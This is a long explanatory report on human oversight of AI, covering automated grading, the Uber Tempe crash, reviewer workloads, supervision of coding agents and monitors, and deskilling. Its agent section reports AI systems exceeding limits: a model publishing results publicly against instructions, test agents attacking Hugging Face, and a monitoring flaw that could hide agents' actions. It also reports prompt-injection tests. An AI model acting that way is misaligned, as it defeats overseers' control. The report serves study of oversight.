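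An overseer who concludes that the feed is broken needs the authority to stop the model. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

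She also needs time to act before the refusal letters go out, and another way to process the applications. Without that fallback, stopping the model leaves up to 2,000 people a day without an answer, so she may let a faulty model run because stopping it looks worse.

Lastly, she must not expect punishment if the stop proves unnecessary. The EDPS reports that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation turns out to be correct. In the earlier example of the payment agent, stopping was worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a real fault was above 10%. An officer who expects equal blame for a needless stop and a missed fault will wait until the chance is above 50%. If she lets the agent run when the chance is 30%, this costs the lender an average of $40,000 more than stopping it would (0.3 × $180,000 − 0.7 × $20,000).

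Moderate weaknesses compound. If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold at once only 59% of the time. An officer who notices 70% of faults would then correct about 41% of them.

### The last seconds in Tempe

In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the overseer was the safety driver, and she had only seconds to act. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road when the car hit her on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report:

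| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object again and plans to steer around her. |
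| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises a hazard. A built-in delay holds back braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The car begins to slow and sounds an alert. |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph. |
| 0.7 after impact | The driver brakes. |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. It had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving, which, together with the delay, left the driver to handle the emergency.

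The driver looked down for most of those seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 44 mph, the car covers nearly 20 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 57 metres to stop. To stop in time, she would have had to start reacting about 2.9 seconds before the impact, when the system had not yet recognised a hazard.

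The alert sounded when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, too late to help. The driver had a brake and permission to use it, but braking in time required her to keep watching the road in a job where nothing happened on most nights. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

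### When review capacity runs out

An attentive overseer can also run out of time because too many cases reach her. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each case handles 15 an hour, and in general:

reviewers needed = cases per hour × minutes per case / 60

If the lender's payment agent asks for approval 90 times an hour, this gives six reviewers. But six would fall behind, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random variation in both arrivals and handling times,

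average wait = t × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where t is the average handling time and ρ is the share of her time that she is busy. With four-minute cases, requests wait 16 minutes on average if she is busy 80% of the time, and 76 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. A deployer that staffs its reviews efficiently will therefore get long delays.

A sudden disturbance is worse. Say the lender has eight reviewers, who can handle 120 requests an hour, and a fault triples the requests from 90 to 270 an hour for two hours. By the end, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half hours. Once requests return to normal, the reviewers can reduce the queue by only 30 an hour, so they need ten hours to clear it. They could have kept up by spending less than two minutes on each case instead of four, but they should review cases more carefully during a fault.

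AI can create the same problem in an office by producing more work for the same reviewers. The Straits Times column reports that Amazon has required senior software engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. If AI doubles the number of changes, each senior engineer has twice as many to review. The column also cites an eight-month study at an American technology company in which higher output from generative AI came with mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

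A queue of this kind formed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In a blog post three days later, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights on 20 December. But the power cut also caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in batches.

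The total amount of work may have been modest. With invented figures, if one crossing in ten had led to a request that took half a minute to answer, the 700 requests would have taken less than six hours. One person could have answered them over a long shift, but if they had all come within an hour, Waymo would have needed at least six people. A power cut makes many cars send the same request at once, and staffing based on an ordinary day doesn't allow for that. The cars also had no good way to handle an unanswered request, because a car waiting in the road is not safe.

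Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It was updating the cars with information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, Waymo is dealing with a shortage of human reviewers partly by having the cars request reviews less often. That could be the right choice if the cars handle such junctions well without help. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, but the figure comes from Waymo and includes an unknown number of crossings where a person helped.

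### The case against requiring oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green argues that requiring oversight may do harm if overseers often lack the time, authority or information to provide it. He reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff remain free to depart from the algorithm, and others require that human involvement be meaningful.

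Green argues from the available research that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They defer to wrong recommendations, override correct ones, and are poor at judging which is which. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that could not defend a biased algorithm on its merits can point to the official who has the final say, and the vendor can do the same when something goes wrong. Consistent with this account, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing, partly because they would keep their discretion to disagree with it.

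The official can then end up taking the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the person inside. In a 2019 passage quoted in the Straits Times column, she writes that the human may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". The moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at that person's expense.

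The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, but punishing her did not address the braking delay or the decision to leave one person alone with a monotonous task.

Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with institutional review. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Canada's directive meets part of this proposal through its impact assessments and expert reviews, but it does not require public approval.

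One reply is that nobody should expect overseers to catch everything, because they are only one layer of protection. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Even a weak layer can help. Suppose limits on the lender's agent prevent half of all wrong payments, an approver catches 30% of the rest, and staff cancel 40% of the remainder in time. Then 21% of wrong payments go through, compared with 30% without the approver.

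This reply assumes that adding a person leaves the other layers unchanged, which Green doubts. If the lender relaxes its limits because someone now approves each payment, and the limits prevent only a quarter of wrong payments instead of half, 31.5% go through, slightly more than with no approver. Experiments on individual reviewers can't show whether organisations relax their limits in this way, so Green's second step has less direct evidence behind it than his first.

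Green's first step is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee AI usefully. Human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but they did better where people outperformed the AI, and radiologists with AI support found more cancers in the large Swedish trial. Green was also writing about government decisions, where the right answer is often unclear and officials may never learn that they were wrong. People may oversee AI better in tasks with quick, clear feedback. Some people would also want a human to hear their case even if this did not reduce errors, and Article 22 of the GDPR protects that interest.

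Requiring evidence before deployment answers much of Green's criticism and is already half of his proposal, and it still allows human oversight where it works. But a single approval cannot account for later changes in applicants, staff or workloads, so someone would have to repeat the tests. A review body also needs real powers, or it ends up like Ofqual's advisory group.

The lender could run such a test before launch. It would insert known errors into old applications and measure how many its reviewers catch, how many sound recommendations they overturn, and how both figures change when the volume triples. It would also stage an unannounced fault and time how long staff take to stop the system and move the work to the fallback. If the reviewers made the results worse at the staffing level the lender could afford, the lender should either not use the model or stop reviewing every case and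 move those hours to random audits and appeals.

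## Supervising AI agents that take many steps

The overseers described so far mostly judge one output at a time. An AI agent takes a series of actions, and each may depend on the ones before it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a typical session, the user gave about four prompts, and each led to around ten actions on average, such as editing a file or running a command. If 0.5% of actions were wrong, and errors were independent, about 18% of sessions with 40 actions would contain at least one error.

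### Why a series of actions is harder to check

A sequence of actions can do harm even when each one looks fine. Suppose the invented lender's agent reads an email that appears to come from a borrower, asking for her loan to be paid into a new bank account. The agent updates her record, sends a confirmation, and the next day pays the loan into the account on record. Staff would allow each action by itself. But if a fraudster wrote the email, the actions together give him the money, and someone who approves only the payment sees that the account matches the record.

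OpenAI had a related problem when it tried out a model built to work alone for long periods. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it followed the task's documents instead and published the results on a public website. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long sessions.

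Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes reviewing every command as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

People also tend to stop watching when an agent works for a long time and nothing requires their attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that a typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. But the longest one in a thousand turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025.

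### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Approach | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whether the next action may go ahead | Many prompts encourage approval by habit, and each shows only one step |
| Approve a plan | Whether the goal and main steps are sound | The agent may depart from the plan or meet something it didn't cover |
| Approve only risky actions | Whether a large payment, for example, may go ahead | Someone has to define in advance what counts as risky |
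| Watch and interrupt | When to step in | She has to be watching, and the harm may come first |

People seem to treat an agent's plans very differently from its single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic suspects that many users approve actions by reflex. The two figures alone don't prove this, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and users would be right to approve 97% of actions if 97% were harmless.

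Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

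The test measured hits but not false alarms. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse commands overall, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. They would be much worse than the lender's reviewer at telling bad cases from good ones, and much more reluctant to object. Developers might be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a test environment, but they also face these prompts every day, which might make them less careful.

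Approving a plan makes better use of a person's attention. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so a plan covers the kind of decision they already tend to make. But approving a plan would not have helped with the fraudster's email, which arrived after the work began. To guard against such an email, the lender would need to approve certain actions whenever they came up.

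### What users do as they gain experience

Many users approve fewer individual actions as they get used to an agent. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

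Anthropic interprets this as a shift to active monitoring. New users who check every action beforehand rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But the figures could also mean that people check less and that the extra interruptions don't make up for it.

Later data from the same company give the first reading some support. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. Experts delegated more, with each prompt setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. But knowing a subject is different from having used an agent for months, and a session can achieve its goal while doing harm that nobody notices.

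Other figures are consistent with users checking less. Users gave missing context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Users may therefore have caught few extra errors as the interruption rate rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Users who choose that mode may or may not be watching the agent closely.

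The comparison by experience is also weak because people who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product and may have trusted it more from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The evidence is fairly clear that experienced users move away from approving individual actions, but it doesn't show that they catch as many errors by watching instead. Researchers could test this by inserting simulated harmful actions into sessions with automatic approval and counting how often users interrupt in time.

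The February study also looked at nearly a million tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where the work was harder to follow.

These figures are rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the labelling, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In validation, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the shares as upper bounds, though Claude may also have missed reviews done later in customers' own systems. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test the output before they release it, which a lender can't do with a payment.

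There is little outside evidence. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in everyday business use tended to be simple and supervised by people. It also cites a 2025 paper by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. Better instructions could explain this finding as easily as weaker checking.

### Agents that stop to ask

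An agent can also return control to the user without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In 11% of cases, it asked for approval before acting.

Such stops save attention because the person gets a specific question when it matters. They help only if the agent treats the situation as uncertain. If the lender's agent took the fraudster's email as genuine, it would have no reason to ask about it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

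The provider's training also affects how readily an agent stops, as OpenAI's more persistent model showed. Whenever the provider changes the model, a deployer that relies on the agent's questions should therefore test again whether it asks them. The lender could give the agent 50 requests with contradictory instructions and count how often it asks before acting.

### Automated monitors

An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that checks what an agent does and blocks some actions or passes them to a person. Anthropic's version, auto mode, checks each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made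 auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

Checking each action separately can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reviews the whole session so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI did not report what share they caught, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

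A monitor mainly adds steady attention. Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, however long the session had lasted. The human testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so having people approve every action as a second layer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

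Results from other testers vary with the cases they chose. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, built attacks on auto mode and helped reduce the share that it missed from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or other content could hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, though they covered only 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an early test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

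The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

People still have to decide whether to allow the actions that a monitor flags. Say the lender's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor flags 89% of the harmful actions and 1% of the rest. An officer gets about 109 alerts a day, nine of them for harmful actions. She has time to review 109 actions, but not 10,000. But if she refused only 13.6% of the harmful actions, as the testers did, she would stop about one of the nine. The lender could avoid this by keeping flagged actions blocked unless she records a specific reason to release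 them.

The lender's staff also have to decide what the monitor should look for, such as a payment soon after a change of bank details, and they should audit a random sample of the actions it did not flag. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How long discovery took in July 2026

Monitoring also has to be fast enough for people to contain the harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to the weekend of 11 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI contacted the company that day but did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

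On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on one of its internal systems and began revoking the affected credentials. The next day it contacted Hugging Face again to have other credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then, about nine days after the attack began, that both companies were investigating the same incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble.

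An interrupt button could not have helped once the agents had finished. The victim also detected the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A deployer can shorten such a delay by assigning one person to compare unusual events across teams and by publishing a contact for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour.

### Pauses and new safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 to improve their safeguards. OpenAI had suspended internal access to its long-running model before the July attack, and restored limited access after adding the session monitor. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*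 (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training after agents took unauthorised action on the internet during tests.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, after fixing weaknesses and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

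On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that their review earlier in the year had found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. It could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

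Anthropic went further on 30 November, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said no security incident had prompted the decision. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will also not use that model in research to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved to teams working on compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards.

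These measures mostly concern how the developers train and test models. A lender whose agent already works with customers still has to supervise it.

### What governments advise

Governments published guidance for such deployers in 2026. Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January, according to its digital ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published their joint guidance on 1 May.

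Singapore's framework is more specific about when a person should give approval. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's powers and access to data beforehand, and define significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. It also covers technical controls throughout the agent's life and training for users. The agency that wrote it warns of automation bias, Fintech News Singapore reports.

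The joint guidance focuses on security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the UK agency's summary, organisations should start with tightly bounded pilots and clearly defined tasks. Before deployment, they should decide who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Assigning these roles would help with a delay like the one in July, which a checkpoint for single actions would not address.

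Selective checkpoints are compatible with Anthropic's argument in February that governments should not require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its test with the 1,053 testers supports it. Oversight can also be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by an employee of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. The letter argues that banks should know which risk each checkpoint reduces and gather evidence on whether it catches material problems.

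For the lender, this means putting a checkpoint at the step that makes a later action dangerous, which may be several steps before any money moves. A change to a borrower's bank details should need approval from an officer who has phoned the borrower on a number already in the file.

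## How reliance on AI weakens skill and judgement

A human checkpoint works only if the reviewer can still judge the case. Regular use of an AI system can weaken the reviewer's oversight in three ways, even if the system never malfunctions. At the invented lender, a credit officer may lose the skill to assess an application without the model. She may keep the skill but stop forming her own view because a recommendation is already on the screen. Or she may form her own view and have the formal right to act on it, but never overrule the model in practice.

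These losses can occur separately. The Polish employment advisors whose managers discouraged overrides lacked the practical authority to change a category, but they may still have had the skill to recognise that it was wrong. A newly hired officer may have full authority and little skill. One loss can also lead to another. An officer who stops forming her own views gets no practice, so her skill fades, and she then has good reason not to overrule the model.

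Losing a skill does not always reduce autonomy. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may get worse at reading maps, but they still choose where to go. Relying on a tool in this way can be reasonable if people choose it freely and someone can still do the task when the tool fails. The lender does not meet the second condition if the officers who would take over have forgotten how to assess a loan.

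Losing independent judgement affects autonomy more directly than losing skill does. Deferring to a reliable source can still be a person's own decision, as when she follows a doctor's advice because she has reason to trust him. She loses some autonomy when she stops considering whether to defer, especially on questions about what she values. People can also form their own judgements but lack the practical authority to act on them. A lender may reasonably automate loan decisions and give the loan officer other work. But if it says that the officer decides while expecting her always to agree with the system, she loses control over her work and the applicant loses the human decision the lender promised.

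### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is an early account of how skills fade among people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then spends most of the time monitoring and takes over when the automatic controls fail.

Monitoring an automated process gives an operator little practice for taking it over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. She may also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy correction. Her knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use. Classroom teaching is a poor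 substitute for practice, since this kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback.

An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for this. Because something has probably gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual, even though she has had less practice.

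The problem may get worse with each generation of staff. Suppose the lender's model handles 1,900 routine applications a day and passes the 100 hardest to officers. Officers who once assessed thousands of ordinary files can probably handle these. Their successors see only the hard cases and may never learn what an ordinary file looks like. Bainbridge raises a similar concern about the automated plants of her day, which depended on the skills of former manual operators that later operators would not have. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

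### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Bainbridge drew on earlier research but did not measure how fast skills fade. Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, have tried to measure this in doctors who use AI. One aim of the examination is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

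*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

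The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors may find fewer growths. The increase came mainly from Poland's suspension of its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the mix of patients may also have changed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred or how long the doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after unusually good months.

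Bainbridge's explanation, that skills fade without practice, fits these results poorly. The doctors still did 648 examinations without AI, only 18% fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes over time did not cause the drop, because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. But that also makes a rapid loss of skill less plausible. Even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before its introduction, though this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or different patients could have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

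The researchers suspect that doctors who had got used to AI became less motivated and focused when working without it. If so, the doctors may have looked less carefully but kept the ability to find growths, and their performance might recover once the AI was gone.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial of what happens after doctors stop using AI. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

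| Doctors | Before AI | AI on | AI off, but in use on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

In both Norwegian groups, the rate without AI did not change significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors seem to have improved, but almost all of the rise in their rate occurred because three doctors with below-average rates did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be a temporary effect that disappears after doctors stop using AI.

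The Norwegian result is also compatible with some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software had not raised their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian study also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That is weak support for the claim that AI makes experienced doctors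 less able. None of these studies lasted long enough to cover the whole career of a doctor who trained with AI.

### Learning with an AI's help

People who rely on AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles. Participants first solved puzzles alone, then could request simulated AI help, and finally worked alone again. They requested help more often when it cost less, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. The paper links the weaker learning to help that replaced people's own reasoning. However, participants chose whether to ask, so some who asked may already have been struggling. The first round of puzzles helps account for this but may not capture every difference between participants. The experiment measured only short-term learning.

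*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 for signs of AI use. Stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the team lists of two major international contests. Among users who joined in the AI era and reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better performance without AI.

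One explanation is that some programmers use AI to learn more from practice while others use it to avoid practising. Contests that ban AI would then select the first group. These findings are correlations, and the strongest programmers may improve quickly whatever tools they use. Still, the findings suggest that how often people use AI is a poor measure of its effect on learning.

### Cognitive surrender

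Even someone who has a skill may not use it when an AI offers an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, while still doing the reasoning. Cognitive surrender is meant to describe a broad habit of depending on AI, whereas automation bias usually refers to particular errors.

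The two Wharton researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants with AI access could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

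In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without AI answered 45.8% of puzzles correctly. Those with access to AI answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the AI raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

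The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. People without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves. Trusting the AI was also fairly reasonable, since participants had no reason to expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time. Based on the experiment's averages, AI access would improve accuracy if the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

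Wrong advice from the AI lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with having no AI, so some people gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own. The experiments don't show whether this becomes a lasting habit, because nobody tested the participants weeks later. They also don't establish the broader claim, reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

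The third experiment tried a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the AI gave them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They still did worse when the AI was set to be wrong (45.5% correct) than without it (64.2%). The researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, so it's unclear which helped.

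### When the loss may be worth it

People have often given up skills because a tool did the job better. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots. They argue the Polish doctors may have been shifting their skills to other tasks. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort looking for them and more inspecting hidden parts of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

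Suppose the lender's officers decide 95% of applications correctly without the model. After years of using it, they get 98% right with it but only 90% without it. If the model is unavailable for 1% of applications, the lender makes about 2,080 wrong decisions in 100,000, compared with 5,000 if it had never used the model. The officers' loss of skill accounts for only 50 of the 2,080.

The result changes if the lender also depends on the officers to notice faults in the model. Suppose a fault adds 160 wrong decisions a day, and officers with weaker skills take 20 days longer to spot it. The delay adds 3,200 wrong decisions, more than the model had prevented.

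Existing data are not enough to determine how often such losses outweigh the gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show people using skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure whether people gain new skills, but not on the scale that people now use AI. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

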